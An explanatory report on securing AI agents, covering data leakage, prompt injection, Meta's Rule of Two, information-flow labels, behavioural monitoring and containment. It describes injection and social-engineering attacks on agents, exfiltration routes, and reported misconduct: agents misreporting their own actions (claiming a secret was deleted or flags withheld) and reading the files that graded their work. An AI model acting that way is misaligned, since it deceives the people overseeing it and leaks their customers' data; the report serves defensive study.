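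AP2's mandates could help settle disputes, since they record what the user and each company saw. But the specification doesn't determine who pays, and the evidence can work against the user. Someone who signed a limit of $1,000 will find it hard to argue that a $900 purchase was unauthorised. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the user after obtaining their consent, in which case the mandate is only as reliable as the provider.

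### What six banks asked for

On 22 September 2026, six banks published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, which warned that shopping agents could lead to more fraud, disputes and data breaches. The banks were ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. They said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections.

The banks also worry that an agent might recommend what suits its provider, even when no attacker is involved. The provider might earn a higher commission from some products, or save on computing costs by recommending them, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The agent might also steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a purchase, whom they act for and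 how they make decisions, including any sponsored options.

The banks proposed that liability should depend on where a risk or error enters the transaction. They also proposed that every company involved should help resolve disputes, and that records should show the customer's instructions, identity and intent. If an agent misread "one printer" as "ten", the agent's provider would probably be liable under this proposal, rather than the bank that processed the payment.

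The proposal would give the companies that build agents a reason to make them safer. It also serves the banks' interests, because customers tend to complain to their bank first and the banks would like others to share the cost. It could be hard to apply, because when an agent follows instructions on a malicious product page, the provider, the shop and the user who set a loose limit may each have contributed to the loss.

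The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the banks plan another paper on how to put them into practice.

### The case for small purchases now

The Berkeley researchers' advice would stop an agent from spending anything until defences improve. A company might reasonably make an exception for small purchases, because it can limit the loss without having to detect an attack. If it puts $1,000 a month in a separate account with no overdraft, the agent can't spend more than that.

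Suppose the assistant makes a hundred $10 purchases a month, and each one takes $2 of a clerk's time to approve. Approval then costs $200 a month. If the assistant would waste 3% of the money without approval, the company would lose $30 a month but avoid the $200, a net saving of $170. With these invented figures, letting the assistant buy without approval would save money unless someone emptied the account more than twice a year. The company would also learn from these small purchases how often its assistant makes mistakes, before deciding whether to allow larger ones.

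The argument is weaker for society as a whole. A fraudster who takes $5 from each of 100,000 agents makes $500,000, while each victim loses too little to investigate. Banks and card networks can see such a pattern, but a single company can't.

A cheap purchase can also do harm. An assistant can spend $10 to register a website in the company's name or send a parcel to a stranger. The exception makes most sense for returnable goods from payees the company has already approved.

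## How is an agent kept from disclosing sensitive data?

A company can limit what its office assistant loses to fraud by keeping only $2,000 in the assistant's account, but it can't limit a leak this way, since a single email can contain the details of every customer. A leak is also harder to reverse than a payment, which a bank can sometimes recover. A stranger who has read a trade secret can't be made to forget it, and can't prove that they have deleted every copy.

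The company can limit how many customer records the assistant opens in an hour, which would slow a large theft. But the harm from a leak depends more on what it contains than on its size. A twelve-character password may be worth more to a thief than a thousand delivery addresses. A leaked medical history is harder to remedy than a leaked password, because the company can't change it afterwards.

### What counts as sensitive

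Credentials, bank details, identity numbers and medical records are sensitive almost anywhere. Trade secrets, such as the prices a company pays its suppliers, are sensitive outside the company. Other facts are harmful only if the wrong person learns them. For example, a courier needs a customer's home address, but other customers shouldn't have it.

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea reported on how agents mishandle data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, sorts the failures into five kinds. An agent may fail to recognise a secret, give information to the wrong audience or break its company's rules on sharing. It may also collect more data than the task requires, or open records and systems that the task doesn't involve. Collecting too much is a failure even if nothing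 leaves the company, because anything the agent has read can end up in a later message.

### How data leaves

| Route | How data can leave | What the company can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | In the text or an attachment | Recipients |
| Calendars and shared files | Guests see an invitation's description, and a sharing setting can open a file to outsiders | Guests and sharing settings |
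| Forms and public posts | The agent types the data into someone else's website or publishes it | Which sites the agent can write to |
| Web addresses | The address itself contains the data | Which exact addresses the agent can open |
| Images and link previews | Software fetches an address automatically in order to display something | Automatic loading |
| The user | The user clicks a link or pastes text that the agent supplied | Which links the agent can show |

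An agent can leak private data just by opening a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so an attacker who owns the site can later read the data in the log. The user may see nothing, because the request can happen in the background while an image loads.

Chat services such as Slack can also leak data when they fetch a link to preview its title and picture. Willison (2024) describes how an agent's reply could cause such a leak, and notes that an app posting to Slack can turn off previews for its messages. According to the security company PromptArmor, the leak can happen as soon as the agent replies, without anyone clicking the link.

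### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

An outsider can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads something the outsider wrote, and can send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name. The theft fails if the company removes any one of these abilities.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data left. But anyone who connects tools from different makers can recreate the combination, and no vendor can prevent that. Willison also distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in security.

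Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- Untrusted input: it can process content from people whom the operator has no reason to trust.
- Sensitive access: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- Power to act: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

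A session here means a period in which the model works from one continuous body of text, and a new session starts with none of the earlier text. Meta says that if a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because it covers paying, deleting and changing settings as well as sending data. In both approaches, the company decides in advance which tools a session will have, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on software recognising a malicious email.

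### The office assistant under the rule

The office assistant has all three properties because it reads email from anyone, looks up customer records, and can send messages and pay invoices. To comply without constantly supervising the assistant, the company has to remove one of these properties.

| What the company removes | What the assistant does alone | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Reads all email, looks up records and drafts replies | Check and send each reply, and make payments |
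| Sensitive access | Reads all email and answers general questions, such as opening hours | Handle anything that involves a customer's record or the company's money |
| Untrusted input | Looks up records, sends order updates and pays invoices that staff have entered | Read email from outsiders and enter the invoices |

Removing the assistant's power to act probably suits this office best, because answering most customers' questions requires reading both their email and their record. Meta's version of this design lets the agent send messages to trusted recipients without approval, so the assistant could still email colleagues.

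Untrusted input is hard to remove because it can come from sources that seem safe. The company's own database may contain a delivery note that a customer typed into a web form, and that note could include a planted instruction. An attacker may also have taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox.

### What harm can two properties still do?

An agent without access to anything sensitive can still do harm if it reads untrusted input and can take actions. It might send fraudulent messages to strangers or fill in forms on public websites. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marked this combination as "safe", and that an exception for it would make the rule less simple. Meta has since changed the diagram.

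If the company removes the assistant's power to act instead, a planted instruction can still change what the assistant tells its user. An email might make the assistant report that Harlow Print has a new account number, and the clerk might then pay the fraudster. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

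An agent that reads only trusted content can still leak data by mistake. Meta says its rule does not cover agents' own errors. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which would limit how much an agent could disclose by mistake.

### What happens when sessions share memory?

Meta's rule applies within a session, but many agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose the assistant reads outsiders' email in the morning, without access to customer records, and saves a summary. In a new session that afternoon, it can open records and send email but sees no outside mail. Neither session has all three properties, but if the summary contains an instruction planted by an attacker, the afternoon session starts with that instruction in it.

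In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents with persistent memory on OpenClaw in February 2026. They gave the agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link in its memory file to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He later added instructions for "holidays". Ash refused to follow them about half the time, and he rewrote them until it complied. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and it also sent them the link without being asked.

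A company can reduce this risk by treating any memory as untrusted if the agent wrote it after reading untrusted content. It can also let only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, pass between sessions. An attacker can still put a false amount in such a field, but not an instruction.

Separating sessions completely also creates a risk. In another test, a researcher changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the change in the channel where they had been talking, because his user ID was still the same. When the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted him as the owner. It then deleted its memory files at his request. Software that checked the user ID before passing on any message would have protected both channels.

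### Requests from the wrong person

In the most serious disclosures in the study, the researchers got the data by asking for it, without using hidden instructions. One of them contacted the agent Ash about a lost email, accused it of breaching his privacy and said time was short. He then asked for a list of recent messages in a particular format. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the emails, Ash sent nine that were unrelated to him.

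Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox for a fictional owner. The researchers had planted an email in it containing the owner's social security number, bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number but disclosed all of this information when the same person asked for the whole email.

These agents apparently refused requests that looked harmful, but a harmless-looking request could still get the same data from them. Doug, one of the agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, became suspicious when a stranger asked to meet its owner. It refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

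Attempts to undo a disclosure were also unreliable. After a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret password, Ash wiped its local email software and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. In a later case, Ash deleted researchers' names from its memory file, but the names remained in the text of the current session.

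Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and didn't try to estimate how often agents leak data. The agents resisted some attacks, including hidden instructions in images and coded text. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent's chat channels. The disclosures are still relevant to an office assistant that answers email from the public, because it has to deal with strangers.

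### Leaks without an attacker

Baek and colleagues tested agents on twelve ordinary tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. Two institutes each built their own version of the tasks, with working email, databases and files, and used another language model to play the user. Each institute ran every task ten times on each of three unnamed models, for a total of 720 runs. The results exclude 17 runs that hit a limit.

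Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some were about whether the agent did the job, and others were about whether it handled data safely, for example by leaving passwords out of an email. The table combines the two institutes' results.

| Model | Did the whole task correctly | Met every safety criterion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| Model B | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| Model C | 52% | 45% | 22% |

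Overall, the agents did the whole task correctly and safely in 27% of runs. Most failures were partial, since the agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every set of runs. But missing one criterion can leave a customer's details on a public page.

Agents that did the job well did not always handle data well. In one task, an impatient customer asked about a delayed laptop and pressed for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C met every criterion for doing the job but failed at least one safety criterion in every run. Model B met all the safety criteria in every run, so the choice of model can make a large difference.

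The agents usually recognised obvious secrets such as passwords. They did worse when a fact was sensitive only because of who would read it, or when a customer kept asking. Some also sent email to addresses they had guessed. In one task, they left out half of a company's domain name, so a new employee's information could have gone to a stranger.

An agent's own account of what it did can be wrong as well. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. A company therefore has to check the messages an agent sends.

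The institutes deliberately exposed the agents to sensitive data, so these percentages do not measure how often agents leak data in ordinary offices. The results also depended on the test environment. On Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs at the Singapore institute and 35% at the Korean one. A language model scored the runs, but people who checked a tenth of them agreed with it on more than 95% of the criteria.

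### Filtering records before the model sees them

An agent can't disclose a record it has never received. Many assistants connect to a database through one account with full access, so any question can bring back any record, and the model has to decide what to pass on. The company can instead have ordinary software attach the current user's identity to each request, so that the database returns only what that user is allowed to see.

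OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so security teams have to verify who the agent is acting for.

When a customer emails the office assistant, the software should give the assistant only that customer's permissions, under the design rule David C recommends. The assistant would receive the status of the customer's order, but not the supplier's prices or anyone else's address. It would then have no sensitive data to reveal to the impatient customer in the laptop test.

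Some tasks seem to require the hidden data. The refund agent needed the risk flag to send the case to a supervisor. Ordinary software could instead check the flag and tell the model only that a supervisor must decide.

The filter depends on knowing who the user is. A name in a chat message is not good evidence of identity, and a fraudster can forge the sender's address on an email. The assistant can partly avoid this problem by sending its reply to the address in the customer's record, whatever address the email appears to come from.

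Filtering gives less protection when staff have broad access. A finance director may be entitled to see every account, so an assistant working for her can collect them all and send them to the wrong person.

### Redaction

Redaction removes sensitive details from a text and leaves the rest. It works best when done before the model sees the text. For example, software can replace a supplier's account number with a placeholder, and the payment service can restore the real number when it makes the payment. The model can then arrange the payment without seeing the number.

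Redaction software can find card numbers and most passwords because they follow patterns. It would probably have removed the social security number from the email that Jarvis disclosed, but it might have missed the medical details, which people describe in ordinary sentences.

A meeting task in the Singapore and Korea study shows the limits of pattern matching more clearly. The notes contained a neutral summary for everyone and a reminder to consider suing the other company, which the agent had to send to colleagues only. Both were in plain English, so no pattern identifies the reminder as sensitive. Someone has to mark it as internal when they write it, or check the message before it goes out.

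Redacting only the outgoing message is even weaker, because a manipulated model can rephrase or encode the data so that it no longer matches the redaction pattern.

### Approved destinations and OpenAI's link safeguards

A company can restrict where data goes without examining what the data is. For example, it could allow the office assistant to email only colleagues and addresses already in the customer database. This would have stopped the messages to guessed addresses, and it would stop an attacker from having the customer list sent to a new address. It would not stop the assistant from sending one customer's details to another.

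Web addresses need a stricter rule. OpenAI considered letting its agents open only well-known sites, but found that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes use a trusted site to send the agent to an untrusted one. It also found that a short list produces frequent warnings, which people learn to ignore.

OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address is in its index of public web pages, which its software compiles without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is there, someone published it independently of the user's conversation, so it is unlikely to contain that user's private data, and the agent can open it automatically. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may share information from the conversation.

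For example, the agent could open a printer manufacturer's public support page, but not the same address with a customer's name added to the end. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that in some cases the user sees the information that would go to the other site and can refuse to send it.

OpenAI claims only that this check prevents quiet leaks through the web address. A page that passes the check can still contain false information or planted instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written by a security researcher outside OpenAI, concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem isn't solved.

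Small exceptions can undermine such a rule. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a similar restriction for Claude, and that Ayush Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer through a gap that Anthropic later closed.

### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a setting that closes many of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT at once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the setting as optional and meant for users at higher risk.

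OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so it doesn't contact the live site. The setting also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web and turns off agent mode and its research tool, Deep Research. Instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. In terms of Meta's rule, the setting removes much of the agent's ability to communicate but leaves untrusted input and sensitive access in place.

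Data can still leak when Lockdown Mode is on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that the setting doesn't affect memory, conversation sharing or network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On personal accounts, ChatGPT can still use data it has already copied from connected apps, but it can't query those apps live or change anything in them. In The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI says that the setting "does not guarantee that data exfiltration cannot happen", and mentions connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks.

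OpenAI also labels some features that use the network "Elevated Risk", which informs users but does not block anything. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that the industry's protections do not yet fully address the risks of such features.

Lockdown Mode suits someone who needs ChatGPT to analyse confidential files and can do without live browsing. It would not suit the office assistant, whose job includes answering customers, but the company could do something similar by blocking all of the assistant's network connections except those to the company's own email and database servers.

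### Labels that follow the data

Tallam proposes judging a message by what the agent has already read, so software has to keep track of what the agent reads. It can do this by labelling each piece of text, a method called information-flow control. The label includes a confidentiality level, c, which might be 0 for public, 1 for confidential and 2 for secret, and a trust value, t, which is 1 if the text's source is trusted and 0 if it isn't.

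A language model mixes everything it reads, so software can't reliably tell which record a sentence in its reply came from. The cautious solution is to label the whole session by the most confidential and least trusted text in it:

c = max(c₁, …, cₙ) and t = min(t₁, …, tₙ).

When the assistant tries to send anything outside the company, a policy engine blocks the message if c is greater than r, the highest level that the recipient may see. It also blocks the message if t is 0 and c is above 0, because an outsider may then be directing the release of private data.

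| What the assistant does | Session label | What it may send to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a clerk's request to chase a late order | Public, trusted | Any message |
| Opens the customer's record | Confidential, trusted | Messages to that customer |
| Reads an email from an outsider | Confidential, untrusted | Nothing until a person approves it |

The order of the steps doesn't matter, because the final label is the same if the assistant reads the email first. The label also never becomes less restrictive during a session, so nothing the model writes can restore permissions it has lost.

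Meta describes two simple versions of this idea. In the first, an agent can browse the web and then open internal systems, but it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens them. In the second, for a programming agent with access to live systems, Meta suggests filtering content by author and having a person review material the filter has wrongly excluded.

Nearly everything the office assistant does involves both an outsider's email and a confidential record, so strict labels would send almost every reply to a clerk. The company could make an exception when the session has opened only one customer's record, already filtered by that customer's permissions, and the reply goes to the address in that record. Even if a planted instruction succeeded, the customer would receive only their own information.

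The labels also have to be correct. OpenClaw's mislabelling of group chats, for example, would make such a system trust strangers' messages. Similarly, if a colleague pastes a stranger's email into an internal note, a filter that checks only the note's author will treat the stranger's words as the colleague's.

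## What does monitoring for anomalous behaviour involve?

If a company relaxes its labels to avoid delaying replies, an attacker may find the gap. The company therefore monitors its assistant to catch what the restrictions let through. Software can do this by tracking an agent's behaviour, flagging anomalies, and either stopping the agent or passing the case to a person. Partnership on AI calls this real-time failure detection.

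The company first records what the assistant does and uses those records to set a baseline. Detectors then compare new behaviour with the baseline, with fixed rules or with the task. When a detector raises an alert, the company has to decide whether it matters and, if so, contain the assistant.

Suppose the marketing manager asks the assistant for a mailing list on the first of each month, so the policy engine allows the assistant to export customer records to a spreadsheet. On 14 October, the assistant opens an email from a stranger about a late parcel. The email contains hidden instructions to export every customer's record and email the file to an outside address, and the assistant starts to follow them.

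### What a log entry should contain

An investigator needs to know who asked for the work, what the assistant had read by then, which tool call it made and what came back. The entry for the export might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and session | 14 October, 10:14:31, session 8812 |
| Who asked | No individual; standing instruction to answer customers' questions about orders |
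| What the assistant had read | An email from an outside address and one customer's record |
| Tool call | Export records |
| Arguments | Customers: all. Format: spreadsheet |
| Source of the arguments | The email |
| Policy engine's decision | Allow, because exports are permitted |
| Result | A file with 3,200 records |

If the log held only the tool's name and the time, this export would look just like the marketing manager's.

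The source of each argument is the hardest field to fill in. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) have the agent report where every value came from and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. A hijacked agent might report this falsely, so their software also searches the untrusted text for each value. If the agent reports that an account number came from the user but the number also appears in a stranger's email, the search will find it there.

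Software outside the agent should write the log. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that an agent's own record contains only what the agent reports about itself. The AgentSpy software runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the network traffic and operating-system requests of every program the agent starts. These records showed that 18% of the runs that passed all their tests included activity unrelated to the task, and that in 7% of them the agent had read the files that graded its work.

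The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give similar advice in their section on operating agents. They advise operators to use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and to hold any request to delete a log until a person has approved it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

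The agencies acknowledge that complete logs are hard to search because they are long and repetitive. The logs can also contain the customer data that the company is trying to protect. The company can reduce both problems by logging a reference to each record and leaving the text in the original database, provided that the database keeps old versions. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to find out what the assistant read.

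### Which signals to watch

For the office assistant, the most useful signals are probably these:

- a new destination, such as an email address or bank account it has never used
- an unusual volume, such as hundreds of customer records in an hour
- an odd sequence of tools, such as an export straight after a stranger's email
- an action unrelated to the task, such as a password reset during a delivery enquiry

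Other agents need different signals. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, suggests counting outgoing emails and retrievals across different customers for a support agent, but commands and code changes for a programming agent. It warns that using the same thresholds for every agent would produce false alarms or miss attacks. A company that watches only processor load and memory use would not notice the export, because a spreadsheet of 3,200 rows takes little computing power.

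Some signals indicate a malfunction rather than an attack. *AgentTether* (2026) describes software that looks for loops, in which an agent repeats a call with identical arguments. AWS recommends scoring the quality of an agent's work, because a sudden drop may show that its behaviour is changing before any volume looks unusual. The six agencies treat poor performance as a possible sign of compromise.

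### Thirty days of normal behaviour

AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advise companies to collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning their detection rules, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend starting with the highest-risk agents. Companies can't reuse their baselines for human staff, because an agent can normally work at speeds and in patterns that would be suspicious in a person.

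Thirty days may still be too short for office work. A baseline recorded from 2 to 31 August would not include the first of a month, so the marketing manager's export on 1 September would look like an anomaly. Year-end accounts would be missing from almost any 30-day baseline. The company can add such events by hand if staff remember them.

The assistant is also exposed while the company collects the baseline data. Help Net Security notes that the highest-risk agents are the ones running during that month. The company could require approval for exports and payments until the baseline is ready. It should also check the data for attacks before treating it as normal.

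AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. The company will need these because a new model or tool can suddenly change how the assistant behaves. But if the baseline adapts without review, an attacker who increases the amount stolen slowly enough can make the theft part of the baseline.

### Fixed rules and statistical deviation

Detectors differ in what information they need and what they report.

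| Detector | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One tool call, or a count over several | Alert or no alert |
| Statistical deviation | Counts and rates over a period | Distance from normal |
| Model of action sequences | The order of tool calls, often with their contents | Whether the sequence fits earlier ones |
| Second language model | The user's request, the action and some context | Whether the action serves the request |

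A fixed rule might raise an alert whenever a session exports more than 20 records after reading email from outside the company. Such a rule works from the first day, without a baseline, and a clerk can understand why it raised an alert, but it misses anything its author didn't foresee. Unlike the rules in a policy engine, it doesn't have to stop the action, so the company can use it for actions that are too common to block.

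A statistical detector measures how far a quantity is from its usual value. If the assistant has opened x records in the past hour, the average is μ and the standard deviation, a measure of the normal spread, is σ, the score is

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Suppose the assistant opens an average of 40 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 8, and the company sets the alarm to go off at a score above 3, which means more than 64 records in an hour. Exporting 3,200 records in one hour gives a score of 395. But a thief who takes 20 extra records in an average hour gives a score of 2.5, and could copy all 3,200 in 20 eight-hour days without setting off the alarm.

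Some quantities normally rise together, and a detector can use this. If x is now a list of measurements, μ the list of their averages and Σ a table of how much each varies and how closely they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For example, the assistant opens more records when it receives more email. Suppose the two counts have a correlation of 0.9 and the assistant opens 56 records in an hour, which is two standard deviations above average. If the amount of email that hour is also two standard deviations above average, D is about 2. If the amount of email is average, D is about 4.6, because there is no extra email to account for the extra records.

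*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) applies this distance to the latest 20 tool calls. The measurements include how often the agent uses each tool, how much the arguments vary and how much time passes between calls.

### Models of normal sequences

Counting calls ignores their order. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, developed an algorithm that learns which tools normally follow which:

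1. All tool calls pass through a gateway, which records each tool's input, output and place in the order. The algorithm doesn't need access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.
2. From earlier normal runs, the algorithm assigns each tool to a level according to how early the agent uses it. Tools that the agent uses in either order share a level.
3. It splits each run into short chains that move down through the levels. A run through tools A, B, C and D, where C and D share a level, becomes the chains A–B–C and A–B–D.
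4. A language model compares chains that use the same tools and writes a rule describing when the final action is appropriate.
5. The algorithm splits each new run in the same way. It flags any chain it hasn't seen before. If the chain is familiar, it checks whether the conditions in the rule hold.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. Sending someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar sequence but fails the final check. Similarly, the office assistant often reads an email, looks up a supplier and pays an invoice. If it looked up one supplier and paid another, the sequence would be normal but the payment would break the rule. An export after an outsider's email would be a new sequence.

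The algorithm depends on clean records of normal behaviour. New runs can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones, so if an attack gets into the training data, later attacks of the same kind may look normal. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so the company has more work to do whenever it gives the assistant a new duty.

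Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, uses a neural network instead of explicit chains. The network compresses an agent's planned steps into a list of 128 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the steps from it. Having trained on normal plans, it reconstructs familiar ones well and strange ones badly. It also converts the user's task into 128 numbers and measures how far they are from those of the plan. Training minimises

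L = L₁ + 0.5 L₂,

where L₁ penalises the network for placing a plan too far from its own task relative to other tasks' plans, and L₂ penalises errors in reconstruction. The detector can therefore flag a plan because its steps don't fit together or because it is a sensible plan for a different task.

Advani first tried averaging the steps and looking for unusual averages. This worked poorly because a single bad step has little effect on the average of a long plan. The order-sensitive network did better, although it too became less accurate on long plans.

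### A second language model as judge

A language model can judge whether an action serves the user's request even if nobody has seen that action before. Running the model at each step is slow and costs money, so Sequeira and Iqbal use it only when cheaper checks are inconclusive.

The system first estimates the probability that an attacker caused a tool call, based on the earlier calls and the sources of the call's arguments. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. If the probability is in between, ordinary software checks whether values such as recipients and account numbers are familiar and come from trusted sources. Some of these calls then go on to a language model, but they made up only about 3% of actions in the main test.

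The model then receives the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls, and short excerpts from any untrusted text that supplied an argument. It is instructed to treat those excerpts as data. For each argument, it decides whether the value came from the text's ordinary content or from a passage that contains orders or claims of authority.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The file contains an account number that the agent has never used, but this alone isn't suspicious because the user asked for the payment. If someone has added "use this account instead" at the end of the file, the judge should block the call. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the judge won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

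Other designs give the judge different information. AlignmentCheck, part of the open-source toolkit that *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes, receives the user's goal, the agent's latest action, and its earlier steps and reasoning. The reasoning may reveal that the agent has adopted a new goal, but it may also expose the judge to the attacker's arguments. Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from the judge for a similar reason.

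### Unusual behaviour and unjustified behaviour

A baseline shows whether an action is unusual for the assistant but not whether the task justifies it, and the company needs to know both.

| | The task justifies it | The task does not justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual for the assistant | Looking up a customer's order to answer their question | Paying a regular supplier's invoice twice |
| Unusual for the assistant | Exporting the first mailing list | Exporting every record after an email about a parcel |

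*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives an example without an attacker. A user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent sends him $30. If the agent often sends small sums, a baseline of its past behaviour won't flag this payment, but comparing the payment with the user's request reveals the mistake.

Shavit's main system makes such comparisons without calling a language model for every action. As with ClawGuard's rules, a language model drafts a plan in advance from the user's request. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any arguments the request determines and sometimes the order of steps. Ordinary software then checks each call against the plan. In one test, the user asked who was coming to a networking event and wanted a summary. The event's description contained a planted instruction to send an email to an attacker. The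 software blocked the email because the plan covered only looking up the calendar and contacts.

Such plans can be incomplete, so Shavit lets the agent look up the user's own data freely, reasoning that an unauthorised lookup does no harm until the agent changes or sends something. A second model reviews the calls that the plan check flags. Like auto mode's reviewer, this model doesn't see the text the agent has read.

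When planted instructions took over part of a session, checking calls against the plan caught 76% of cases, while the behavioural detectors caught at most 12%. But the plan check did not help detect when someone else had taken over the user's account. The software writes its plan from whatever the account's user asks for, so if a thief logs in as a clerk and requests all the customer records, the export will match the plan. A baseline might still catch the theft if that clerk has never asked for an export before.

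Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, tested the system on recordings of earlier runs rather than on working agents. The explanation of why the two methods differ doesn't depend on those results, so a company has good reason to use both.

Checking an agent's actions against its task is harder when the task is broad. "Deal with today's email" could justify using almost any of the office assistant's tools, and the company can't rely on a stranger's email for the details. One answer is to write a plan in advance for each of a few fixed categories of email, such as order enquiries and invoices, and then sort incoming emails into those categories. An attacker might still get an email into the wrong category, but couldn't add a tool to that category's plan.

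### From the alert to containment

In the incident on 14 October, the assistant exports the records at 10:14:31. A second later, the volume detector gives its score of 395 and the sequence detector finds no earlier export that followed an outsider's email. A judging model confirms that answering a question about one parcel doesn't require 3,200 records.

The company must decide in advance how to respond, because the assistant could email the file within seconds. AWS advises automatic containment above a set level of severity, with human judgement for less clear cases. AgentTether's thresholds depend on the action, so a smaller departure from the task triggers a warning when an agent is about to destroy something than when it is gathering information. The six agencies also recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the office assistant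 made slightly more lookups than usual, it might therefore lose its export tool until a clerk had looked at the log. A complete export combined with a stranger's email justifies stopping the assistant at once.

AWS's automated isolation has three steps, in this order:

1. Software saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and unfinished operations, so that investigators have evidence.
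2. It attaches a rule to the agent's identity that denies every request. The identity itself remains available for the investigation.
3. It notifies other systems that depend on the agent. "Circuit breakers" in those systems then switch to a fallback, such as sending new invoices to a clerk.

Stopping the program without revoking its access isn't enough, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. But taking the snapshot before revoking access gives the assistant time to act. If the snapshot takes ten seconds and sending the email takes four, the assistant will have sent the customer list before it loses access. AWS aims to isolate agents within minutes, which would be too slow here. The company should have the policy engine hold all further tool calls as soon as the alert goes off, and only then take the snapshot.

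Guidance from SANS and AWS, as described by Help Net Security, recommends containing an agent on four layers at once: revoking credentials and suspending sessions; blocking outgoing traffic; disabling tools and freezing the agent's state; and restricting data while increasing logging. It also recommends circuit breakers that suspend an agent without waiting for a person to confirm, since a warning won't make an agent reconsider as it might an employee.

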